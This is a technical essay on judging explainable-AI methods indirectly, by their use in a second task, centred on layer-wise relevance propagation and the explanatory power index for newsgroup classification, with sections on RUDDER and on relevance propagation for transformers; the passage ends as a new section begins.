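# Indirect evaluation of explanations: document classification and return decomposition

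## What it means to judge an explanation by its use

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to show why a trained model gave a particular output. Many of its methods explain one prediction at a time by assigning a number to each part of the model's input. These numbers can be wrong, and researchers disagree about how to check them. The usual tests compare the numbers with the model itself or with an answer known in advance. A less common test uses them as the input to a second task and measures how well that task goes. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, described this kind of test in a few sentences and gave two examples, one from document classification and one from reinforcement learning.

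### Relevance scores and the missing answer key

A network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might receive the sentence "I like this movie", an example from *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* by Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022). For each class, the network computes a classifier score, which measures the evidence for that class, and it chooses the class with the highest score. If the score for "positive" is 2.5, an explanation might split it into 2.1 for "like", 0.3 for "movie", 0.1 for "I" and 0 for "this" (the numbers are invented). Each of these is a relevance score, which measures how much one part of the input contributed to the model's output. A word that counted against "positive" would get a negative score.

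Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, start from the simplest recipe for such scores:

Rᵢ = [∇f(x̃)]ᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Here f is the function that maps an input to a classifier score, x is the input, and x̃ is a nearby reference input whose score is zero. The first factor measures how steeply the score changes when feature i changes, and the second measures how far feature i is from its reference value. A feature therefore gets a large relevance only if it differs from the reference and the model is sensitive to it. This works for fairly simple models. In a deep network, the gradient varies so much between inputs that it resembles noise, and a sensible reference point is hard to find. Researchers have developed many other methods to deal with these problems. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. Occlusion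 blanks out one part of the input at a time and records the drop in the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards, layer by layer, until all of it is distributed over the input features.

The methods often disagree. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four methods to a single prediction of diabetes from one network. SHAP, which samples many combinations of present and absent features, counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input, counted it as evidence in favour.

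An explanation can't be checked by looking up the right answer. Samek and colleagues point out that the right answer would have to come from an expert who understands how the network decides, and such an expert would hardly need the explanation. Anyone who reads English knows that "like" carries the praise in "I like this movie", but the network may have learned to use something else. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) therefore distinguishes ground truth about the data (the features that determine the label) from ground truth about the model (the features that influence its prediction, even if they are only accidentally correlated with the label). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model used, so it has to be judged against ground truth about the model.

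### Direct tests, and how each can go wrong

A direct evaluation tests an explanation against the model it explains or against a known right answer. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, reports 41 metrics for doing this, drawn from 362 sources. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite several studies that tested such metrics and all found that many widely used ones are unreliable and behave differently across experimental settings.

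A popular test, deletion, removes or scrambles the part of the input that the explanation ranks most relevant, then the next most relevant, and records how the classifier score falls. A steeper fall counts as a better explanation. Samek and Müller concede that a method can be designed to optimise this criterion directly. They give occlusion as an example, and add that it does worse than LRP by other criteria. Rawal and colleagues formalise the argument for a wide class of perturbation metrics. They write the metric as a loss that compares the model's outputs on artificially altered inputs with the outputs that the explanation implies for them, then define a new explanation as whatever minimises that loss at each input. By construction, no other explanation can score better on the metric. With squared error and Gaussian noise, the new explanation is LIME.

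Rawal and colleagues found the same bias in practice. They reproduced a known attack in which a model bases its decisions on a protected attribute such as race or sex, but behaves differently on artificial inputs so that LIME or SHAP ranks a harmless feature first. They then tested whether two perturbation metrics would score the correct explanation above the manipulated one, and the metrics failed in half of the trials.

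Deletion can also reward the wrong thing when there is no attacker. Samek and colleagues removed pixels from a photograph of a dog in the order set by integrated gradients. The network's score fell most of the way after 10 per cent of the pixels were removed, although the dog still looked almost intact. Integrated gradients had found the pixels the network was most sensitive to but missed much of the pattern it was using.

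Image explanations can also be tested with the pointing game, which checks whether the most relevant point lies on the object that the class is named after. This test assumes that the network used the object. Samek and Müller describe a competition-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, because many horse photographs in the dataset carried one. An explanation that puts the relevance on the watermark is correct about that classifier, but the pointing game counts it as a miss.

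Researchers try to close this gap with toy tasks that have a known answer. In one that Samek and Müller describe, a network has to add or subtract two numbers within a sequence of otherwise random ones. A network that does this accurately must have used those two numbers, so the experimenters can check how closely the relevance scores correlate with them. This only shows how the scores do on a toy task, and it depends on the network having no other way to get the right answer. Many synthetic benchmarks don't meet that condition, because their designers decide which features matter when they generate the data, and a model may reach the right label using other features. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues address this by removing one component of a synthetic input and taking the change in the model's output as that component's true importance. Nine widely used methods showed significant limitations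 on the benchmarks they built this way. But the formula for true importance is essentially the one that defines occlusion, so methods of that family presumably have an advantage.

Human judgement is slow, and Samek and Müller note that it soon becomes impractical as the number of explanations grows. People can also misjudge what helps them. In an experiment cited by Schuff and colleagues, participants rated one of two decision-support systems as more helpful and trusted it more, but performed significantly better with the other.

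Axioms can be used to judge explanations without an experiment. A theorist states a property that every explanation must have and proves that a method has it or lacks it. Conservation, for example, requires the relevance scores to add up to the output, as 2.1, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 2.5. Passing is weak evidence, because an explanation that gave 2.5 to "this" and nothing to the other words would pass too. A fuller set of axioms singles out one answer, the Shapley values of game theory, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. But calculating them still requires a decision about what the model's output is when a feature is missing. Samek and colleagues give two options, setting the missing features to zero or averaging over the values they would be likely to take, and these can give different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) claims more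 generally that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions.

### The indirect proposal

Samek and Müller suggest that researchers instead take explanations and "use them for solving other tasks". In an indirect evaluation, researchers use an explanation as the input to a second task and judge the explanation by how well that task goes.

The first example is a 2017 study by Arras and colleagues, who computed a relevance score for every word in a document and used the scores to combine word vectors into one representation of the document. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word, learned so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The argument is that if a simple classifier can sort the documents accurately from these representations, the word scores must have been good. Arras and colleagues turned this accuracy into a measure they called the explanatory power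 index.

The other example is RUDDER, a reinforcement learning method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2018. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. For example, the agent might play a game in which picking up a key on move 3 makes it possible to open a chest on move 50.

- A state is the situation at one step, such as the agent's position and whether it holds the key.
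- An action is a move that the agent makes in a state.
- A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state.
- A reward is the number that the game gives out after an action.
- An episode is one complete run of the game.
- The return is the sum of all rewards in one episode.
- A delayed reward is one that arrives many steps after the action that earned it. The chest pays a point on move 50, and picking up the key on move 3 pays nothing.

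RUDDER trains a network to predict the return, calculates how much each step contributed to the prediction, and gives the agent that contribution as a reward at that step. It assigns relevance scores to moves in a game, whereas Arras and colleagues assigned them to words in a text. The second task is to learn a good policy from these rewards.

Samek and Müller class such tests as functionally-grounded. The term comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations by the part people play in them. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work with the explanations, as when doctors make diagnoses. In a human-grounded one, people (often lay people) do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal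 proxy for the quality of the explanation. Deletion and the pointing game are also functionally-grounded. The indirect tests differ from these two because they check whether some piece of work goes better with the explanations, as an application-grounded evaluation does, but with a machine doing the work.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a functional proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it, but they also allow one while a method is immature or where experiments on people would be unethical. They list the question of which proxy suits which application as an open problem. Later evidence suggests that their caution was justified. Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate the output of ten question-answering systems from a public leaderboard, along with five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. The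 correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings also weakened over time, and in places turned negative, which Schuff and colleagues attribute to developers optimising for that score. The automatic scores measured mostly overlap with human annotations, so these figures do not apply to document classification or games. However, a second task is still a proxy, and developers can tune their methods to it in the same way.

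AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, use "indirect" differently, for stand-in tasks such as locating an object in a picture. They use "targeted-network evaluation" for experiments in which explanations improve performance at something else, such as recognising noisy images, which comes closer to what Samek and Müller had in mind. AlRegib and Prabhushankar found no consensus on which task to use for targeted-network evaluation.

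### From a task score to a verdict on the explanation

Samek and Müller write that performance on the document task reflects the quality of the word scores, but they do not explain why it should. The reasoning seems to be that if the model, the data and the second task are kept fixed, and the task score is higher with explanations from method A than with explanations from method B, then A explains the model better.

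Holding everything else fixed makes the explanation the only systematic source of the difference (chance aside). It does not yet make the difference one of quality. For that the inference needs three premises:

1. The task requires what a good explanation contains.
2. That information enters the task only through the explanation.
3. The task score responds to it, so that a better explanation produces a higher score.

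Judging an explanation by its use in a second task can fail in several ways. If the task were to guess how long a film review is, good relevance scores would not help, and a higher task score would not be evidence of a better explanation. If the task were to judge the review's sentiment, but the second classifier received all the words along with their scores, it could get the answer from the words alone. Random scores might then do as well as careful ones, which is why a run with random or equal scores is the obvious control. A task so easy that every explanation reaches 99 per cent cannot show a difference between them, and a learner whose results vary widely between runs hides any difference there is.

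Rawal and colleagues give a small example where the inference works. A model receives two unrelated features and outputs 1 whenever the first is above zero, ignoring the other. Explanation A ranks the first feature highest, while explanation B ranks the other one first. In their test, AXE, the task is to predict the model's output for a data point from the top-ranked feature alone, by averaging the model's outputs for the point's nearest neighbours. Accuracy is about 1.0 with A and about 0.5 with B, which is no better than chance. AXE also identified the correct explanation every time in the attack on LIME and SHAP, where correct explanations scored at least 0.955 and manipulated ones at most 0.765.

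The case depends on the features being unrelated. If they rose and fell together, the ignored feature would recover the output almost as well as the feature the model uses. The first premise would then fail, because the task would require only a feature that predicts the output, whether or not the model used it.

### Faithful and useful are different things

A task score most directly measures usefulness, or how much an explanation helps in a given second task. It does not necessarily measure faithfulness, which can conflict with usefulness.

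The film review network might have learned to rely on a single word because, in the training data, people who enjoyed themselves happened to write "movie" and people who did not wrote "film". A faithful explanation of "I like this movie" would then give all the relevance to "movie", while an unfaithful one would give it to "like". If the second task is to sort reviews from another website, where everybody writes "movie", using only the top-scoring word of each review, the unfaithful explanation works much better. It would still be worthless to an engineer who wants to repair the network, because it does not reveal the fault.

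Schuff and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate faithfulness from convincingness. A faithful explanation stays the same, but the model it came from is replaced with one that decides differently. The explanation is no longer faithful, yet users will find it exactly as convincing as before. A task score will also stay the same if the explanation is the only thing passed on from the model and the task's target doesn't depend on the model. AXE has some protection against this because its target is the model's own output.

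How much it matters whether a useful explanation is also faithful depends on what the explanation is for. RUDDER uses a network that predicts the return in order to compute each step's contribution. If those contributions help the agent learn a good policy, they serve their purpose even if they don't accurately reflect how the network works. Somebody who explains a document classifier usually wants to know how it decides, and an unfaithful explanation fails that purpose even if it is useful for something else.

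## Tracing a text classifier's decision back to single words

Samek and Müller's document example begins with a text classifier and a way of scoring its words. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) trained two kinds of classifier on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages to internet discussion groups on twenty topics such as space, medicine and computer graphics. They used 11,314 messages for training and 7,532 from a different period for testing. The best of their convolutional neural networks classified 80.19 per cent of the test messages correctly, and a support vector machine, a much simpler model, classified 80.10 per cent correctly. Because these accuracies are so close, a difference between the two models' explanations is unlikely to come from one model being more accurate.

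### From word vectors to a class score

The network receives each message as a sequence of 300-dimensional word vectors. These come from word2vec, a small model that learns to predict a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors. Words that word2vec does not cover get a vector of zeros. Arras and colleagues cut each message off after 400 words.

The network's first layer slides a set of filters along the text. The best network has 800 of them, each covering two neighbouring words. At position t, filter j computes

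aⱼ(t) = max(0, uⱼ · x(t−1) + vⱼ · x(t) + bⱼ)

where x(t) is the vector of word t, uⱼ and vⱼ are weights that the network learned in training, and bⱼ is a learned constant, the bias. Taking the maximum with zero turns every negative result into 0. Each filter therefore works as a detector for some kind of word pair. The next layer, max-pooling, keeps only the highest value that each filter reached anywhere in the text. If mⱼ is that value, the score for class k is

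sₖ = Σⱼ mⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ

Networks whose filters covered one word or three words reached 79.79 and 79.75 per cent.

The support vector machine takes as input a list of 70,631 tf-idf values, one for each word in the training vocabulary. Each value is based on how often the word occurs in the message, with more weight given to words that few training messages contain. The model doesn't use word vectors or word order. The class score is a weighted sum of the tf-idf values plus a bias.

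### Passing the score back to the words

LRP explains one class at a time. It starts from that class's score and works back to the input layer by layer. The relevances in every layer must add up to the score, a property called conservation.

In the output layer, each filter receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the score:

Rⱼ = (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) · sₖ, with zⱼₖ = mⱼwⱼₖ + (bₖ ± 0.01) / F

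F is the number of filters, so every filter takes an equal share of the bias. The 0.01 is a stabiliser with the same sign as the score. It matters when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99 to a neuron, their sum is 0.01, and without a stabiliser they would receive 500 and −499 times the relevance the neuron passes on. The stabiliser doubles the denominator, which halves these factors.

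Max-pooling follows a winner-take-all rule. The position where a filter reached its maximum gets all of that filter's relevance, and the other positions get nothing. At the convolution layer the proportional rule applies again and splits the relevance over the 600 numbers that make up the two word vectors at the winning position. Adding up the relevances of a word's 300 components gives one score for the word. (These scores later serve as the weights in the document summary vectors.)

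If we ignore the biases and the stabiliser, filter j has relevance mⱼwⱼₖ. A component with value x that enters the filter with weight v gets a fraction xv/mⱼ of that relevance, so it receives x · v · wⱼₖ. This is the component's value times the gradient of the class score with respect to it. LRP on this network is therefore close to an older method, gradient times input, and differs in how it handles the biases and the stabiliser.

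The support vector machine has only one layer, and its decomposition fits on one line:

Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ + b/D

Here wᵢ is the class weight of word i, xᵢ is its tf-idf value, and D is the number of different vocabulary words in the message. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (Horn, Arras et al., 2017) uses the same formula but divides the bias by the size of the whole vocabulary, so even absent words get a small share. The model gives no reason to prefer either version, because the bias doesn't belong to any word and is divided among them only to satisfy conservation.

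### Sensitivity analysis on the same text

Arras and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, which scores each input by the squared gradient:

Rᵢ = (∂sₖ/∂xᵢ)²

Suppose a text contains two words, "orbit" with the vector (2, 0) and "the" with the vector (1, 1). The classifier multiplies each word vector by the class weights (1, −1) and adds up the results. The word "orbit" contributes 2·1 + 0·(−1) = 2 and "the" contributes 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so the score is 2. LRP assigns 2 to "orbit" and 0 to "the", which add up to the score.

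The gradient is (1, −1) for both words, because the class weights are the same for every word. Sensitivity analysis squares these entries to get (1, 1) and adds them, so both words score 2. The two scores add up to 4, which is the squared length of the gradient and has no fixed relation to the classifier's score. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a small change in a word vector would change the output. Changing "the" slightly would affect the output as much as changing "orbit" slightly, even though "the" contributes nothing to the output.

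Adding the word "doctor", with the vector (0, 1), contributes −1 and lowers the score to 1. LRP gives the word −1, while sensitivity analysis again gives it 2. Sensitivity analysis cannot mark a word as evidence against a class, because its scores are squares and so are never negative. Its lowest possible score, 0, means that a small change to the word would have no effect. A word that is strong evidence against the class can easily get a high score and rank among the words that support it.

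Sensitivity analysis does somewhat better on the real network than in this example, because max-pooling makes the gradient zero for every word outside the winning positions. LRP also gives those words zero relevance. Arras and colleagues compared the two rankings on 1,165 test messages from three groups and found that they agreed on the most relevant word in 81.9 per cent of cases, on the top two in 42.6 per cent and on the top four in only 4.0 per cent. On the support vector machine, they agreed on the top word in 50.9 per cent of cases. For that model, sensitivity analysis reduces to the squared class weight, which is the same in every message whether or not the word occurs in it. Horn and colleagues give a related reason for not judging relevance by the weights, which is that a classifier may give a large weight to a word that identifies a class but appears in very few of its documents.

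### What the word scores revealed

The preprint, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), reports the same accuracies as the journal article. It also lists the words with the highest LRP relevance for three of the twenty topics: space, medicine and computer graphics. For space, the best network's list begins with "spacecraft" (11.0) and "orbit" (10.8). Some listed words never occurred in the training messages, but the network could still use them because word2vec had placed them near words that did.

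The support vector machine's lists of top twenty words contain some odd entries, including the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho" for space and "she" for medicine. The word "henry" occurred 201 times in the training messages, 79.1 per cent of them in the space group, presumably because somebody called Henry posted there a lot. In one message about space, the words "sickness", "mental" and "distress" also counted as evidence against medicine.

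Arras and colleagues conclude that the network produces better explanations than the support vector machine. This is true if a good explanation names words a reader would expect. But the support vector machine did count "henry" as a sign of space, and the explanation reports this correctly. The machine's score is a sum, and apart from the share of the bias, LRP only lists the terms of that sum. The odd lists are therefore evidence about the model, and they would help someone looking for its flaws.

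### Deleting words to test the scores

To test the scores directly, Arras and colleagues deleted words and watched how the network's accuracy changed. They used the 4,963 test messages with at least 100 words and deleted up to 50 words from each by setting their vectors to zero. This is a fairly gentle form of deletion, since the network already knew zero vectors from words that word2vec does not cover. They computed the relevances once, on the intact message, and tried three orders:

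- From messages that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words most relevant to the true class first. Good scores should make accuracy fall quickly.
- From misclassified messages, they deleted the words least relevant to the true class first, beginning with those that spoke against it. Good scores should make accuracy rise.
- From misclassified messages, they deleted the words most relevant to the wrongly predicted class first. Accuracy should again rise.

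LRP produced the largest change in all three experiments, ahead of sensitivity analysis and of random deletion averaged over ten runs. Sensitivity analysis failed most clearly when the task was to remove evidence against the true class, where it changed accuracy even less than random deletion did. Its scores are squared gradients, so deleting words in ascending order starts with words that score zero and make no difference, while random deletion occasionally removes a harmful word.

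Accuracy fell faster in the networks with two-word and three-word filters than in the one with single-word filters. Arras and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the wider filters respond to combinations of words, so that deleting one word also disrupts their response to neighbouring words.

The experiment makes a good case against sensitivity analysis. It provides less evidence about LRP's own rules, because Arras and colleagues did not include gradient times input, which LRP nearly matches on this network. Winner-take-all relevance can also differ from the effect of deleting a word. Suppose a filter for space vocabulary reaches 5.0 at "orbit" and 4.9 at "spacecraft" later in the text. LRP gives all of that filter's relevance to "orbit", yet deleting "orbit" lowers the filter's output only to 4.9, because "spacecraft" then supplies the maximum. Deleting fifty words one after another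 hides much of this difference, since the word with the second-highest value may be deleted soon after the first.

Arras and colleagues left the support vector machine out of the deletion test. Removing a word from a list of word counts is a different operation from setting a vector to zero, so the two models' curves would not be comparable. Deletion can rank two explanation methods on one model, but it gives no common scale for comparing two models. Arras and colleagues wanted such a scale, so they used an indirect evaluation.

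### LRP for transformer language models

Current language models are transformers, and the rules above do not cover them. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these attention weights to average the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key,

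A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

where softmax is the function that turns the comparisons into weights. The proportional rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum. In AV the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text, and there is no obvious way to say how much of a product is due to each factor. Transformers also rescale their activations at many points, dividing them by their own standard deviation (LayerNorm is the common form of this).

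*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and LayerNorm as the main reasons why simple gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. It therefore treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviation as constants. The product AV is then an ordinary weighted sum of values, and the proportional rule works again. The drawback is that no relevance reaches the queries and keys, so the explanation leaves out why the model attended to one token and not another.

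Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) restored that part in *AttnLRP*. Their method gives each factor in a product half of the product's relevance, similar to an earlier rule for the recurrent networks in RUDDER. The half given to the attention weights then passes back through the softmax by gradient times input. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on language models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b and report that it is more faithful than the alternatives.

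AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance. A softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, and gradient times input passes none of the relevance of those weights back to the inputs. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) defend this in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* by comparing the default weights to a bias, which does not belong to any input.

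The same study compared the methods on a task in which a language model had to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. The right explanation was assumed to be the verb's subject. The dataset has about 29,000 examples from natural text. Among the examples that the model got right, the scores below give the share in which the subject was one of the two most relevant tokens. "Gradient" is the size of the gradient, which is sensitivity analysis or a close variant of it. ALTI-Logit also splits up the output score, but it does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers.

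| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Gradient times input, which would have done almost as well as LRP on the newsgroup network, is close to chance on GPT-2 and not far above it on Llama, so the propagation rules clearly matter on transformers. However, no set of rules is best on every model. AttnLRP leads on Llama but comes behind both ALTI-Logit and the older LRP on GPT-2, and the same pattern holds for larger versions of the two models. The study does not explain why. Like the pointing game for images, the benchmark also assumes that the model relied on the intended evidence, in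 this case the subject. In "the keys to the cabinets are", a model could get the plural from "cabinets" instead.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic problem with splitting products in half: the relevances depend on the order of multiplication, even when the function is the same. For example, if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 3 and 4, their product is 24. A program that computes (x₁x₂)x₃ first splits the 24 into 12 for x₃ and 12 for the bracket, and ends with relevances of 6, 6 and 12. A program that computes x₁(x₂x₃) ends with 12, 6 and 6. In two small attention networks that computed the same function in different orders, the AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

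You et al. evaluate explanations by comparing them with leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to single tokens. On a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, LRP with constant attention weights had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. They attribute much of the error to the softmax rule, mainly in the middle and later layers.

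Leave-one-out is a doubtful standard. In the product example, setting any one factor to zero removes the whole 24, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 72, and no method that conserves relevance can reproduce them. You et al. also ran a deletion test, which compares deleting the most relevant tokens first with deleting the least relevant first. A larger gap between the two results is better. On the full-length reviews, the gap was 6.75 for LRP with constant attention weights and 6.36 for AttnLRP, but only 3.14 for leave-one-out. Removing words one at a time presumably misses words whose evidence overlaps, which are common in long reviews. The two direct tests therefore disagree about which explanation is better, even on the same model and dataset.

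LRP has become easier to run. Arras, Puri and colleagues show that both transformer versions of LRP are equivalent to gradient times input with a few altered gradients, so one ordinary backward pass is enough. This made AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the same shortcut to forecasting models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP over the graph of operations that deep learning software already records, aiming to cover any architecture. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's scores to reduce false statements while a model is producing its answer.

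The rules are still unsettled. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing versions of LRP for transformers neglect the relevance of a token's position. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which explains models of gene activity in cells, tries several combinations of rules on each model and keeps the one that scores best on a faithfulness test. The chosen combination differs from model to model. This is a sensible way to get a usable explanation, but because the combination was chosen by its score, that score is not independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

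## Classifying documents by their word relevances

Deleting words did not allow a direct comparison between the convolutional network and the support vector machine, so Arras and colleagues compared how well a simple classifier could sort the newsgroup messages by topic using each model's word relevances. They define one model as more explainable than another if its word relevances help more with a task of this kind.

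The idea had a precedent in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014), which used the size of a network's gradients to pick out a document's important sentences. It then compared a separate classifier's accuracy on those sentences with its accuracy on random sentences and on sentences picked by simple rules. That classifier received ordinary text, whereas Arras and colleagues use weighted sums of word vectors, and the weights turn out to carry more information than a ranking of the words.

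### From word scores to a summary vector

A document summary vector is the sum of a message's word vectors, each weighted by the relevance of its word:

dᵢ = Σₜ R(t) · xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is component i of the vector of word t, and R(t) is that word's relevance score. The result has 300 components and lies in the same space as the word vectors.

LRP gives each of a word's 300 components its own relevance, Rᵢ(t), and adds these up to get the word's score. The element-wise form of the summary vector leaves out that addition and weights each component separately:

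dᵢ = Σₜ Rᵢ(t) · xᵢ(t)

Arras and colleagues expect the element-wise form to help with words that have several meanings. Word2vec gives "drive" the same vector in a message about hard disks and in a message about cars. If some components of that vector reflect the computing sense and others the driving sense, a network that classifies the message as computing will rely mostly on the computing components, and the element-wise form will mainly keep those.

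The word-level and element-wise forms can differ even on a two-word text. In the earlier example, "orbit" is at (2, 0), "the" is at (1, 1), and the weights for the class, here called "space", are (1, −1). LRP gave "orbit" a relevance of 2 and "the" a relevance of 0, so the word-level vector is 2·(2, 0) + 0·(1, 1) = (4, 0), and "the" contributes nothing. Its relevance is 0 because its two component relevances, 1 and −1, cancel. The element-wise form uses them separately, so "the" adds (1, −1) and the vector becomes (5, −1).

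The support vector machine has no word vectors. Its summary vector has one component for each of the 70,631 words in the vocabulary. Each component is the word's relevance, or 0 if the message doesn't contain the word. Since each word has only one number, there is no separate element-wise form.

Arras and colleagues also built document vectors without using an explanation method. With equal weights, the 300-component vector is the average of the word vectors, and the 70,631-component vector records which words occur. With tf-idf weights, rare words get more weight. Neither weighting depends on a trained classifier.

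### The explanatory power index

The explanatory power index (EPI) is the best accuracy that a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches on the summary vectors. Arras and colleagues compute it in five steps:

1. For every test message, explain the class that the model predicted and build the summary vector from that explanation.
2. Scale each vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
3. Split the messages at random into two halves. Classify each message in one half by finding the K closest vectors in the other half and taking a vote among their true topics.
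4. Repeat this for 10 random splits and average the accuracy for each value of K.
5. Report the highest of these averages.

The evaluation leaves out 25 test messages that had fewer than two words after preprocessing, which leaves 7,507. Choosing the best K on the same messages used to compute the EPI makes the EPI slightly too high for every method.

Nearest neighbours is a sensible choice for the second task because it learns no weights, so it does well only if messages on the same topic already lie close together. A more powerful classifier could make up for a poor explanation by learning to reweight the components.

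The index also has practical advantages. Building the vectors doesn't require the true topics of the test messages, because each explanation is of the model's own prediction. The true topics are used only when the neighbours vote. The method doesn't remove words from the messages, so the model never processes artificial inputs. Any classifier that yields word scores can have an EPI, so the index can be used to compare models even when their deletion curves are not comparable.

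### The results

The table gives the EPI for each kind of weight, with the best K in brackets. The last row adds the accuracy of the classifier itself for comparison.

| Weights | Network, one-word filters | Network, two-word filters | Network, three-word filters | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, element-wise | 0.8045 (10) | 0.8076 (10) | 0.8034 (13) | – |
| Sensitivity analysis, element-wise | 0.7924 (9) | 0.7993 (9) | 0.7931 (10) | – |
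| LRP, word-level | 0.7792 (8) | 0.7847 (8) | 0.7793 (7) | 0.7978 (14) |
| Sensitivity analysis, word-level | 0.7773 (6) | 0.7767 (8) | 0.7739 (6) | 0.7837 (17) |
| tf-idf | 0.6816 (1) | 0.6816 (1) | 0.6816 (1) | 0.7592 (1) |
| Equal weights | 0.6208 (1) | 0.6208 (1) | 0.6208 (1) | 0.6669 (1) |
| Classifier's own accuracy | 0.7979 | 0.8019 | 0.7975 | 0.8010 |

With twenty topics of about equal size, guessing would score about 0.05. The standard deviations over the 10 splits lie between 0.0037 and 0.0061.

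Arras and colleagues compared the methods using a t-test that corrects for the overlap between random splits. At the 0.05 level, element-wise LRP on each of the three networks is significantly better than tf-idf weighting of word vectors, and LRP on the support vector machine is significantly better than tf-idf in its own space. The best network's EPI is significantly higher than the support vector machine's only at the weaker 0.10 level. They report no test of LRP against sensitivity analysis.

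They also projected the vectors onto two dimensions and coloured each message by its true topic, with the topics sorted into six broad groups. Element-wise LRP on the best network produced clearly separate clusters, while tf-idf and equal weights produced no visible structure.

### LRP against sensitivity analysis

LRP has the higher EPI in all seven pairs, but the gaps are small. On the best network, the gap is 0.0083 in the element-wise form and 0.0080 in the word-level form. On the network with one-word filters, the word-level gap is only 0.0019. The gaps are at most about three standard deviations and often less than two. They could still be real, since both methods were presumably run on the same splits and a paired comparison would cancel some of the variation.

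The form of the vector affects the EPI more than the choice of method does. On the best network, switching from word-level to element-wise vectors raises the EPI by 0.0229 for LRP and 0.0226 for sensitivity analysis, nearly three times the difference between the two methods. Element-wise sensitivity analysis scores higher than word-level LRP, 0.7993 to 0.7847. Comparing only these two scores would suggest that sensitivity analysis explains the network better, even though LRP scores higher when both methods use the same form of vector.

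The deletion test separated the methods much more sharply, because sensitivity analysis couldn't identify words that count against a class. This defect lowers the EPI by about one percentage point. An indirect evaluation needs a task score that rises and falls with the quality of the explanation, and the EPI does so only weakly here.

### The network against the support vector machine

The index was motivated by the comparison between the neural network and the support vector machine. The best network scores 0.8076 and the support vector machine 0.7978. Arras and colleagues take this as evidence that the network has more explanatory power, in line with its more sensible lists of relevant words. But the two models' vectors also lie in different spaces, with 300 components for the network and 70,631 for the support vector machine.

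Tf-idf weights, which use no explanations, reach 0.7592 in the support vector machine's space and only 0.6816 in the network's, so the two spaces are not equally easy to work in. If we measure each model by its improvement on tf-idf, the network looks far better, with a gain of 0.1260 against 0.0386 for the support vector machine. If we compare only the word-level scores, which a reader of the explanation would see, the support vector machine scores higher, at 0.7978 against 0.7847. It isn't obvious which comparison is right. One could say that the support vector machine's vectors are already element-wise, because each word has its own component, but a ranking that depends on such choices is poor evidence about the models.

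Arras and colleagues point out that the network's vectors are much shorter for a similar EPI. This helps with storage and search, though a good part of the benefit comes from word2vec.

The three networks are easier to compare because their vectors lie in the same space. Their EPIs differ by at most 0.0042, about one standard deviation. The EPIs rank in the same order as the networks' accuracies, and each is about 0.006 above its network's accuracy. With only three networks, this pattern could be a coincidence, but there is a reason to expect it.

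### The predicted class inside the vector

Tf-idf and equal weights depend only on the text, but relevance scores also depend on the class they explain, which in the EPI is the model's prediction. A summary vector built from these scores can therefore encode the prediction itself, regardless of what it captures about the words. Arras and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and the argument that follows is an inference from their formulas and figures.

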